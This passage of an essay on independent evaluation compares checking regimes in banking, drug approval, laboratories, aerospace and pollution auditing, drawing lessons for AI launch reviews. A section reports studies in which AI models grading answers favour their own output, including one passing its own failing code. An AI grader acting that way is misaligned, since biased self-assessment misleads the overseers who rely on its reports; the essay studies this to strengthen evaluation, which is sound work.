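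Two points in this guidance apply particularly well to AI launches. The FDIC warned that business staff are unreliable critics of the models they use, because they rarely question a result that favours them. An AI company's sales staff might complain about a model that refuses too many requests but never mention one that refuses too few. The guidance also suggested looking for a pattern of actual cases in which validation changed a model or its use, as evidence of its influence. A board could ask how many launches its evaluators have altered in the past two years. If the answer is none, either the models needed no changes or the company ignored its evaluators.

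The guidance allowed developers and users to do some of the validation, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further work of its own.

In April 2026 the three federal bank supervisors replaced all this with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. It keeps effective challenge and the standard of "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". But its section on validation drops the call for people without a stake in the result, and it ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to how the bank organises its risk staff. The supervisors have a point, since a separate reporting line doesn't make anyone a good critic, but an outsider can check an organisation chart much more easily than the rigour of a review.

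The new text also accepts schedule pressure as a reason to use a model before full validation. The old one allowed this when, for example, the bank lacked data. The Federal Reserve now gives the example of "an urgent business need", provided that the bank pays closer attention to the model's limits and considers controls on its use. The guidance creates no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving" and leaves banks to work out suitable controls for them.

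### Industrial Bio-Test and the quality assurance unit

In the early 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, outside Chicago, was one of the largest American laboratories testing chemicals on animals. Makers of drugs and pesticides paid for the studies and sent the results to regulators, who largely took them on trust. In 1976 scientists at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) noticed that some of the laboratory's data looked wrong. Investigators then found missing records, invented results, and dead animals that staff had replaced without recording it. In 1983 a federal jury convicted three of the laboratory's former officials of fraud.

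The FDA responded with rules on good laboratory practice, published in December 1978. Section 58.35 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations requires every laboratory that does safety studies for the agency's use to have a quality assurance unit. The unit keeps a copy of each study plan, inspects studies in progress and compares the final report with the raw data. It must immediately report any problem likely to affect a study's integrity to both the scientist in charge and management. It also signs a statement for the final report that gives the dates of its inspections.

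The laboratory's management sets up and funds the unit. For any given study, the unit's members must be entirely separate from the people who direct and conduct it. A scientist in a small laboratory can therefore check a colleague's study one day and run her own the next. An AI company could do the same with researchers from different model teams, though each team would know that the other would later check its work.

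The unit can't stop a study or withhold a report. Its findings normally stay private, because section 58.15 exempts them from the records that FDA inspectors may demand. The exemption makes it safer for the unit to write frankly, but outsiders can't easily see whether management ignored its findings. The FDA partly compensates by inspecting laboratories and their raw data itself, which it needs to do because a unit that reports to management is little use when management takes part in fraud.

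### The unit that can reject a batch

Drug factories have a much stronger internal checker. In 1940 and 1941, the Winthrop Chemical Company sold tablets of the antibacterial drug sulfathiazole that contained a sedative by mistake, and nearly 300 people died or were injured. The FDA began tightening its manufacturing requirements, which grew into a detailed code over the following decades.

Under section 211.22 of the same title, a manufacturer must have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. Section 211.192 requires the unit to review production records before a batch is released, and requires the company to investigate any unexplained discrepancy. The company appoints and pays the unit's staff. Under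 the regulation's definition, the unit can be a single person, although FDA guidance is that quality staff should be independent of production.

Employees in the quality control unit can stop a release, and three features make that authority workable. The specification is written before the batch is made, so any dispute is about whether the tablets meet it, not what the standard should be. The batch is held by default. Federal law also treats a drug as adulterated if the factory didn't follow the manufacturing rules, even if nothing is wrong with the tablets, so an executive who ships over the unit's objection exposes the company to seizure and prosecution.

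The comparison with AI is weaker on the cost of a veto. A factory that rejects one batch loses that batch and makes another the next week. An AI company has perhaps a few major launches a year, each of which takes months of work, and a good part of its revenue depends on each one. Its evaluators may also have no agreed specification to test against. The quality unit is good evidence that insiders can hold a veto, but mostly where each veto costs the company little.

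### Data monitoring committees

The committees that monitor clinical trials were created to address a foreseeable problem rather than in response to a scandal. In a large trial, neither the patients nor their doctors usually know who is getting the drug. If nobody looks at the results until the end, patients may go on taking something that is killing them. If the people running the trial look early, they may start to treat patients differently or change the trial to fit the results so far. In 1967 a group chaired by the statistician Bernard Greenberg, advising the US National Heart Institute, recommended having outsiders review the results during the trial.

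A data monitoring committee typically consists of a few doctors and at least one statistician who take no part in running the trial. It sees the accumulating results for each treatment group, but the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) does not. The committee then recommends continuing, changing or stopping the trial. The sponsor appoints and usually pays the members, and the FDA advises it not to appoint people with serious conflicts of interest. FDA regulations require a committee only for certain emergency research done without patients' consent, but large trials of life-threatening diseases commonly have one.

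A well-known case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Doctors were widely prescribing drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, on the reasonable theory that the irregular heartbeats caused deaths. In April 1989 the trial's board recommended stopping treatment with two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. In the first published count, 56 of 730 patients taking these drugs had died, compared with 22 of 725 taking a placebo. Investigators who believed in the treatment might have waited for more data.

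The committee's recommendation doesn't bind the sponsor. The committee has influence because it holds information the sponsor lacks, and because the sponsor would look bad if it continued a trial after being advised to stop. An AI company could copy part of this by having evaluators keep some test results from the training team until the model is final. This would also stop the team from tuning the model to those tests.

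Committees that monitor drug trials also have to avoid mistaking chance for a real effect when they check results repeatedly. If a drug does nothing and the committee checks for an effect at the usual 5% significance level at five evenly spaced points in the trial, the chance that at least one check looks significant is about 14%. The sponsor and statisticians therefore set stricter thresholds before the trial starts. Under the common O'Brien-Fleming scheme, the difference between groups must exceed about 4.56 standard errors at the first check, 3.23 at the second, 2.63 at the third, 2.28 at the fourth and 2.04 at the last. This keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%, and the trial stops early on only if the effect is very large. A company that tests five checkpoints and launches the first one to pass has the same problem, and it too could set the pass marks before seeing any scores.

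### The FDA's approval and its deadlines

In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, whose solvent was poisonous. The company had not tested the mixture for safety, and more than 100 people died. A law passed the next year required companies to send the FDA evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But if the agency did not object within 60 days, the company could start selling the drug.

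Thalidomide nearly went on sale in the United States under that default. The company seeking to sell it applied in September 1960, but the FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Elsewhere the drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require companies to show that a new drug is both safe and effective and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Congress made no launch the checker's default and put the burden of proof on the company, which had the information.

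The company still designs, runs and pays for the trials, but it must submit full reports of its investigations to the FDA. The agency's statisticians can reanalyse data on individual patients, and its inspectors can visit hospitals and factories. The agency can also refuse approval because the tests were inadequate, without having to show that the drug is dangerous. Ethics rules bar FDA staff who must file financial disclosures from owning shares in the drug companies they regulate, and most staff with a say in approvals must file them.

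By the late 1980s, FDA reviews often took more than two years, and drug companies and patients, particularly people with AIDS, complained that people were dying because of the delays. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 introduced industry fees to pay for more reviewers. The fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million in fiscal year 2025, and fees now cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of reviewing drugs. In return, the FDA commits to deadlines. For drugs with a new active ingredient, it aims to act on 90% of standard applications within ten months of the end of a 60-day filing period, and on 90% of priority applications within six months.

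This combination of fees and deadlines could make reviewers less independent, and statistical studies have examined whether it affects their decisions. The system has some safeguards. The company owes the fee whether or not the drug is approved. The clock starts when the application arrives, so a company that finishes its trials late can't shorten the review. If the company submits a major amendment during the review, the agency can extend the deadline by three months. If the agency misses the deadline, the drug is not automatically approved.

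The evaluators in the imaginary AI launch of 1 October had no such protection. A company could adopt the FDA's clock without a change in the law by promising its evaluators a fixed number of weeks from the day they receive the final checkpoint.

The FDA is less independent in its funding. No reviewer's salary depends on one drug, but Congress must renew the fee programme every five years, and the FDA negotiates the performance goals with industry before each renewal. Drug companies as a group therefore have a say in the terms on which the agency reviews their products.

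### IV&V in space and nuclear power

After the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, the commission that investigated the accident and a later National Academies committee both called for stronger independent checking, and in 1993 NASA founded its programme for independent verification and validation. The programme has its own facility in West Virginia. NASA's central safety office oversees and funds it, which makes it financially independent of the projects it checks.

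NASA's software rules require independent verification and validation (IV&V) for its most important projects and any others the head of safety selects. The project must give the IV&V reviewers the source code, requirements and other development material they need. It must also respond to each issue they raise and track it until it is closed. The reviewers can't halt a launch, but they can take an unresolved problem up through the safety organisation, which has its own route to the top of the agency. NASA has had accidents in which such routes failed.

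IEEE's Standard 1012 sorts systems into four integrity levels by how severe and how likely a failure would be, and adds checking tasks at each higher level. It associates full technical, managerial and financial independence with the highest level, where a failure could kill people or lose the mission, and does not demand it for all software. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has endorsed the standard for the software in reactor safety systems.

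Nuclear rules also address schedule pressure about as plainly as any in these fields. Appendix B to part 50 of the commission's regulations requires quality assurance staff to report to a high enough level of management to have "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". It does not require an outside organisation, and the people who verify a design may work for the same company as its designers, as long as they did not produce the design themselves.

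### Aviation's objectives "with independence"

Aircraft makers began to put software into flight systems in the 1970s, and regulators needed a way to judge it. RTCA, an American standards body for aviation, published the first version of its software guidance, DO-178, in the early 1980s. No single crash prompted the guidance. The current version, DO-178C, was published in 2011, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts it as a way to show that software is fit to fly.

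DO-178C lists objectives that the developer must meet, such as showing that the code does what the requirements specify, and marks some of them "with independence". The number marked this way depends on how serious the effects of a failure could be.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of which with independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 |
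| C | Major | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

Independence here requires only that someone other than the developer of an item verify it, or that a tool do an equivalent check. The verifier can work alongside the developer. Quality assurance staff must also have the authority to make sure that developers correct the problems that the staff find. The manufacturer employs all of these people. The FAA can refuse to certify the aircraft, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's employees, an arrangement that drew severe criticism after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX.

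AI companies could borrow DO-178C's selective use of independent checks. Even at Level A, fewer than half the objectives need a second person. An AI company could let the training team test a model's tone and formatting, and reserve its separate evaluators for questions such as whether the model helps people make weapons. It would first have to rank the possible failures by severity, and someone other than the training team should probably do the ranking.

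### Why large software firms gave up separate testers

While these industries were adding checkers, some of the biggest software companies were removing them. Microsoft had long employed thousands of specialist engineers to test its developers' code. Its search engine group merged the two roles, and in 2014 the company did so more widely, making developers responsible for testing their own code. Yahoo dropped its separate quality assurance teams at about the same time, and Facebook had grown without such teams. Google kept a central testing organisation whose staff did not report to the product teams. According to Whittaker, Arbon and Carollo's 2012 book *How Google Tests Software*, the company deliberately kept this organisation small so that developers could not leave the testing to somebody else.

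The firms had sensible reasons. Handing code to another team and waiting for results took days or weeks, which mattered once companies released updates daily instead of every few years. Developers who knew that testers would catch their mistakes took less care. Programs could run most of the checks automatically. A web company could also release a change to 1% of its users, watch for errors and reverse it within minutes, which reveals many faults better than laboratory tests can. Yahoo executives told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2015 that their engineers made fewer mistakes after the change. They were judging their own reform, so this isn't strong evidence, but the effect on developers' care is plausible.

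Not all faults suit this method. In October 2018 Microsoft released an update to Windows 10 that deleted some users' files. It withdrew the update within days, but reversing the update did not bring the files back. Microsoft counted reports of lost data from about one in 10,000 installations. Some volunteers testing early versions had reported the problem before the release, but their reports had not stood out among the rest. A separate testing team might have missed the problem too.

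The software firms' argument therefore holds for AI models when faults show up quickly and the company can undo them. If a chatbot becomes too verbose, users complain and the company restores the old version. The argument fails when a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, because it cannot recall the copies. It also fails for harm that doesn't appear in usage statistics until too late, such as help with a biological weapon. AI companies often hire engineers from these same software firms, who may naturally bring the habit with them without asking which kind of fault they face.

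### The designs compared

The company being checked pays for the checking, directly or through fees, in every design below except NASA's. Only two of the checkers, the drug factory's quality unit and the FDA, can block a release outright, and in both cases the law penalises a company that goes ahead anyway.

| Checker | Who appoints | Who pays | What the checker sees | What the checker can stop |
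|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor of a listed company | The board's audit committee | The company | Accounts and supporting records | Nothing directly; can refuse to certify the accounts |
| Validator of a bank's models | The bank | The bank | The model, its data and its documentation | Whatever the bank's own policy allows |
| Laboratory quality assurance unit | The laboratory's management | The laboratory | Study plans, work in progress and raw data | Nothing; reports to management |
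| Drug factory quality unit | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | Production records and test results | Any batch |
| Data monitoring committee | The trial's sponsor | The sponsor | Interim results for each treatment group | Nothing; recommends to the sponsor |
| FDA reviewers | The government | Industry fees and taxpayers | Full study reports, patient data, trial sites and factories | Sale of the drug |
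| NASA IV&V | NASA's central safety office | The same office | Source code, requirements and other project material | Nothing; can take problems higher |
| Independent verifiers under DO-178C | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | The software item and its requirements | Nothing alone; quality staff can insist on corrections, and the FAA can refuse certification |

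## Controlled experiments on who judges and who pays

An experiment can show how much it matters who pays the checker if researchers change who chooses, pays or does the judging in some cases and leave similar cases alone. Comparing these industries can't show this, because they also differ in their laws, their technology and how easily anyone can spot a bad check. The experiments here involved factories, accountants, student programmers and AI models used as graders. None involved a real launch decision, so how much we can learn about AI from each one depends on how closely its setting resembles a launch decision.

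### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In 1996 its High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to submit an environmental audit every year. A private audit firm visits most of the smaller plants for about a day in each of three seasons, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and reports to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator can fine a plant, close it or cut off its electricity.

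Under this system the plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. As safeguards, the court limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant and let the regulator take away a dishonest firm's certificate. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants told Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, that the audits were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors can't have taken all the measurements. DeAngelo's definition of audit quality requires an auditor to find a fault and report it, and these auditors weren't looking for one.

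The researchers randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system for 2009 and 2010. The regulator approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, one of the study's funders.

| | Old system (240 plants) | New system (233 plants) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
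| Who paid | The plant | A central pool of money raised for the study |
| Fee | Negotiated, about 24,000 rupees on average | Fixed at 45,000 rupees in the first year |
| Re-checks | None until the last season | A random 20% of readings |
| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |

For the re-checks, staff from engineering colleges arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. In the second year, auditors still earned an average of 45,000 rupees per audit, but the half whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

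Near the end of the second year, the colleges also re-checked some plants that were under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in chimney gases, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. An auditor inventing a reading would have reason to choose one just below the limit, because it would pass without looking suspiciously good.

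Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one, a fall of roughly 80%. They still weren't perfectly honest under the new system, since too many of their particle readings sat just inside the limit. Better firms signing up doesn't fully explain the improvement, because fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and the same firm reported more pollution when the plant wasn't choosing and paying it.

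About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator enforced the limits. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Accurate reports changed what a plant did only if the regulator was likely to act on them, and the same may be true of accurate evaluations at an AI company. The size of the effect depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11 standard deviations.

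### Why the parts of the reform can't be separated

The experiment can't separate the effects of the central pool, the random assignment, the re-checks and the bonus, because every plant under the new system got all four. With only 473 plants, the researchers couldn't have tested each part separately and still got a meaningful answer.

The parts also depend on one another. If a central pool pays auditors but plants still choose them, plants can choose lenient ones. If auditors get a higher fee and nobody re-checks their work, they can keep the extra money or share it with the plant. If re-checks are the only change, auditors who want to be rehired still have a reason to be known as lenient. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old fee, they couldn't afford to measure anything.

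Two findings, neither from random assignment, suggest which parts of the new system mattered. When the accuracy bonus began, reported pollution at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the others, interrupting a steady decline, though anything else that changed at the same time could have contributed. Auditors who had recently had a re-check at a plant under the old system also became more accurate at such plants, even though those plants still paid them. So some of the benefit probably came from checking the auditors rather than from their independence. Gujarat is fair evidence for having AI companies fund evaluators through a common pool, but it also supports re-checking the evaluators' work.

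The Gujarat experiment resembles an AI launch in ways that laboratory studies don't: the auditors were professionals, real money was at stake, and they dealt with the plants repeatedly. But a pollutant has a legal limit and a standard way to measure it, so a re-check can show whether the auditor was right. Someone could re-run an AI evaluator's automatic tests in much the same way, but it is much harder to re-check a biologist's judgement that a model wouldn't help much with a weapon.

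The researchers also had 42 audit firms to assign in the first year, whereas AI has few competent evaluators. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, which for AI might mean keeping one evaluator for several releases. They also warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if the re-checkers began colluding with the auditors.

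### Bias that a reward for accuracy doesn't remove

Many of the Gujarat auditors must have known that their numbers were false. But an evaluator can also be sincerely wrong, and then paying her to tell the truth does little good. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman tested this in three experiments in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010).

In one experiment, 139 auditors from a Big Four accounting firm judged five cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half imagined that the company had hired them as its auditor, and the rest imagined working for an outsider who was considering investing in it. The company's auditors approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the investor's auditors, a gap that chance would produce less than 4% of the time. The participants had strong reason to be careful, since they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen and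 had signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". The experiment had no neutral group, so the investor's auditors may have been too strict rather than the company's too lenient.

In each of the other two experiments, 112 ordinary volunteers were paid to negotiate the sale of an invented company in groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. The agents first advised their clients, then privately gave the experimenter an estimate of the company's value. They were told to be impartial and would earn $3 if they came within $3 million of a panel of professors' estimate, which was $14 million, so an agent who wanted the money had no reason to bias the estimate.

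In the first of these experiments, agents still shaded their valuations in their clients' favor. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents put it at $9.8 million. The gap didn't detectably depend on whether agents earned a flat fee, a share of the client's result or a chance of future business. But with only 56 agents spread over six combinations of role and pay, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of pay.

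The last experiment paid every agent a flat fee and varied how well agents knew their clients. Some never met their clients, some sat beside them but exchanged only paperwork, and some chatted with them for a few minutes first. The estimates were $16.5 million for sellers' agents and $11.3 million for buyers' agents, again with no clear difference between the arrangements. Agents knew their role had affected their estimates but underestimated the effect. Sellers' agents thought it had added about $1.1 million, but their estimates were $2.4 million above the professors' estimates. More than half the agents bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the right answer, but only a quarter were.

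The experiments involved a $3 reward and a few minutes' conversation, so they provide little evidence about large sums or long working relationships. The volunteers also weren't experts in valuing companies. The results do suggest that arguing for one side can distort a person's later judgement, even when that person is trying to get it right.

Paying for accuracy seems to have helped in Gujarat, probably because an auditor there could earn the bonus by taking a sample and writing down the number, whereas the agents had no number to write down. If that is the explanation, bonuses and re-checks suit the parts of an AI evaluation that produce a count, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request. They would help less with judgement calls, such as whether an alarming result reflects a fault in the model or in the test. For those, a company would do better to pick someone who hasn't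 already argued for the launch.

### Programmers who couldn't run their own code

If arguing for a product distorts judgement, building it may too, which raises the question of whether developers should test their own work. In the early 1980s, IBM engineers developed a method called Cleanroom, in which programmers are not allowed to run the code they write and instead check it by reading and reasoning about it. A separate tester then runs the code, mainly to measure its reliability rather than to help the programmers debug it.

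In *Cleanroom software development*, Selby, Basili and Baker (1986) tested the method in a University of Maryland course. Student teams, nearly all with three members, had six weeks to build the same electronic message system. Ten teams used Cleanroom in 1982, and five teams the next year could run and debug their programs as usual.

| Average result | Cleanroom teams | Other teams | Chance of such a gap by luck |
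|---|---|---|---|
| Required functions delivered | 82.5% | 60.0% | 9% |
| Final tests passed, ignoring repeats of the same failure | 92.5% | 80.8% | 6% |
| Final tests passed, counting repeats | 78.7% | 59.2% | 13% |
| Number of deliveries made | 4.1 | 2.6 | 0.6% |

All ten Cleanroom teams made every scheduled delivery, compared with two of the five other teams. Most of the Cleanroom programmers missed being able to run their programs, but 81% said they would use the method again.

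Both groups had the same independent tester, Selby himself, who tested each delivery and told the teams what had failed, so the result doesn't prove that independent testing works. The experiment varied only whether developers could also test for themselves, and those who couldn't did no worse and perhaps better. The evidence that they did better is weak. The groups came from different years rather than being randomly assigned, so Selby also knew which method he was testing. One of the five comparison teams was a single experienced programmer, and without that team the 9% and 6% in the table rise to 20% and 13%.

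A training team can't work without testing, because training a model consists largely of testing and adjusting it. But it could do without practice on the evaluators' own tests. The Cleanroom experiment is some evidence that developers can stay on schedule while preparing for a test they can't practice on, though its developers were students working for a grade on a program of about 1,500 lines.

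### AI models that grade their own relatives

An AI company may need to score tens of thousands of answers before a launch, far more than people can read, so it often has a model grade them. The most convenient grader is usually the company's previous model. This is self-review, even though no employee grades their own work, because the same company built both models, probably from much of the same data and with the same idea of a good answer. The older model may also have written some of the newer one's training examples or scored its attempts during post-training. In that case, a high grade is weak evidence of quality, as it would be from any grader that helped train the model.

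A model that ranks its own answers first isn't necessarily biased, since they may be the best. The fair test is to keep the answer the same and change the grader:

self-preference = average rank from other graders − rank from the model that wrote the answer

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference in eight recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen as the number of places higher each model ranked its own answers than the other seven did on average. Each model answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work, then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing who wrote them. Every model favoured itself, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for a Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Showing the graders the names reduced the average by only 0.09 places, so hiding names gives little protection.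 Doctors haven't finished reviewing the answers, so it is not yet known whether the other models' rankings were any more accurate.

When a company uses last year's model to grade this year's, the grader is related to the model but not identical to it. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) isolated that case with four families of older, freely downloadable models, each family being one developer's series. No model graded its own output. Each family still got between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support from graders in the same family than from other graders, and adjusting for human opinions of the answers didn't shrink the effect. Familiarity may explain a good part of it, since graders predicted text from their own family more easily.

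Awuni and colleagues also show that a grader's bias toward its own model family is easy to mismeasure. Comparing a Qwen grader's support for Qwen with its support for other families suggests a bias of 16 points, while the same comparison for Yi suggests none. The results differ because Qwen wrote better answers. When the answers stay the same and only the grader changes, both families show a bias of 7.6 points.

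Models can favor their own output even when the criteria are objective. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge whether computer code would pass particular tests, which a program can check exactly. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code about 20 times as often as it passed failing code from unrelated models. Among problems of similar difficulty, it still did so roughly 7 to 15 times as often. These ratios compare small error rates, since GPT-5 was right 97% of the time overall, and most other models showed much less bias or none. On a test of medical conversations, GPT-5 gave itself about 4 extra points out of 100, enough for a model that deserved 87 to reach a pass mark of 90.

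Graders differ in whether they favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that, after adjusting for quality, GPT and Claude models favoured their own families, while Llama and Mistral models did not. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a large Qwen model scored a smaller Qwen model 2.8 points lower than other graders did. *UDA* (2025) reports biases from −38% to +90% on a single set of questions, depending on the model. A company therefore has to measure its own grader's bias on its own tests rather than rely on a standard correction.

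Direct evidence on how older models grade their successors is scarce. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) includes one example, in which LLaVA-1.5-13B, an older model that reads images, tended to favour later models in its series. But if a company asks the old model whether the new one is an improvement, the old model is comparing its own answers with the new model's, and may favour its own. The risk of an undeserved pass is greatest when the new model has to reach a fixed score or beat a rival company's model.

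These experiments have large samples and test the kind of tool that AI companies use, but the answers graded were mostly medical advice, code and general conversation, not tests of dangerous abilities. A grading model has no salary, shares or launch date to meet, so its bias is evidence about technical independence, not about how people behave under pressure. Moving the evaluators to another manager wouldn't fix this bias if they kept the same grader. Using models from several developers helps; Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it. A company that doesn't want to send an unreleased model's answers to a rival can run other developers' downloadable models on its own computers. It can also have people re-check a random sample of the grades, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

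## Statistical studies of deadlines, fees and separate approval

Researchers study the pressures of deadlines and consulting fees through records, such as the dates on which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved drugs and the safety problems that followed. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these records cover real decisions, some of which led to deaths. But nobody randomly assigned strict or loose deadlines to the FDA, or lucrative consulting contracts to auditors, so the drugs that regulators approved under pressure, for example, may have differed from the others to begin with.

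### What a pile of decisions at a deadline reveals

Suppose a regulator without a deadline approves about ten drugs in each month of the review cycle. With a deadline at the end of month ten, it approves thirty in that month and hardly any in the next two. The increase shows that the timing of approvals changed, but the deadline may have made some decisions earlier and others later. The regulator cut reviews short only for those of the twenty extra drugs that it would otherwise have approved later. It would have approved the rest earlier, but let them wait because nothing forced a decision before the deadline.

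To learn whether the decisions got worse, researchers compare what happened to the drugs afterwards. This comparison can understate the harm of hurrying if only some of the drugs in a group were hurried. If hurried review raises the rate of later problems from 5% to 15%, and the regulator hurried 40% of the group, the group's overall rate will be 9%.

Comparing drugs approved just before the deadline with other drugs can also suggest that the deadline caused harm when it did not. Drugs with clear evidence may win approval early, leaving the doubtful ones for the deadline, and doubtful drugs would cause more problems even after an unhurried review. A good check is to compare the drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs that took equally long to review before the deadline was introduced, which should have been about as difficult to judge.

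### Drugs approved just before FDA deadlines

Since 1992 the FDA has promised to finish most drug reviews by fixed deadlines. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs the agency approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new boxed warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. FDA staff disputed the work in a letter to the journal, and the researchers corrected their data that year but kept their conclusion.

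A longer follow-up, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), studied timing and safety separately. It examined the approval dates of 1,034 new drugs from 1950 to 2008. Before 1992, approvals of standard drugs did not peak in month ten or month twelve. When the deadline for these drugs was twelve months, approvals peaked in month twelve. After 1997 the deadline was ten months, and the peak moved to month ten. It is hard to explain this shift by anything other than the deadline. The pattern is less clear for priority drugs, which have a six-month deadline, because approval rates peaked in month six but were also high in months seven and nine.

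The safety analysis covered 337 drugs from the deadline era and adjusted for the disease treated, the number of earlier drugs for that disease, the company's experience, priority status and the year. The ranges below are calculated from the reported standard errors.

| Later event | Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline, relative to others | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New boxed warning (odds) | 3.3 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
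| Withdrawal for safety reasons (odds) | 6.9 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts (number) | 1.7 times | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| A dosage form discontinued (odds) | 1.5 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The ranges are wide because safety withdrawals and new boxed warnings are rare. If 5% of drugs normally have a given problem, a study needs about 430 drugs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Carpenter and colleagues had 337 in total. In a sample that small, only large estimates reach statistical significance, so those that do are probably too high. The direction of the association is better supported than its size. Carpenter and colleagues got similar results when they matched the groups' drugs on measured characteristics, and when they compared the drugs approved just before the deadline with drugs approved at the same stage of review before 1992.

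The most damaging objection comes from Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, who argue in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 analysis leaves out obvious confounding variables and uses data with several clear errors. In their corrected data, the link between time limits and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's 2008 letter, so this is partly an agency defending its own decisions, but that doesn't mean the errors aren't real.

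It's also possible that more time wouldn't have helped. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, looked for predictors of later safety problems in the information available during review. Drugs that had a boxed warning from the start, or received priority review, were more likely to have serious problems later. Other easily quantified information generally didn't predict these problems, and the researchers concluded that reviewers might not have been able to avoid them with the data they had. That conclusion goes a little far, because most of what a reviewer does with an extra month, such as rereading an odd case or arguing about the label, is hard to quantify.

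The lost time may matter most for a drug's label. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2003 survey by government inspectors in which FDA staff worried about rushing to finish labels at the end of a review. The FDA also sent fewer drugs to its outside advisory committees after the deadlines were introduced, although the evidence that drugs approved just before a deadline were especially likely to miss this step is weak. In an AI launch, the filters and usage limits that the company settles in the final week would be the equivalent of the label. Evaluators could finish every test properly and still have no time to check whether those safeguards work.

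These findings do not prove that the deadlines did more harm than good, because patients also got drugs sooner. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the net benefit may have been positive.

### December, month-ends and Thanksgiving

Deadlines can be unofficial. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that 15% of American drug approvals between 1980 and 2016 came in December, about twice the average for the other months. December's share was 21% in their data from Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. Approvals also rose at the end of each month, before Thanksgiving in the United States only, and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries only.

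Cohen and colleagues knew of no regulator with a calendar-year target. The FDA counts its output by fiscal year, which ends in September, so an official quota should have produced a September rush. They think that reviewers like to finish pending work before a break. They suggest that reviewers do so by approving applications because approvals are visible output, while the harm from a bad one may take years to appear.

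Among drugs for the same disease approved in the same year, those approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects. The gap grew with December's share of the year's approvals, with about 10% more reports per December drug for each additional nine percentage points.

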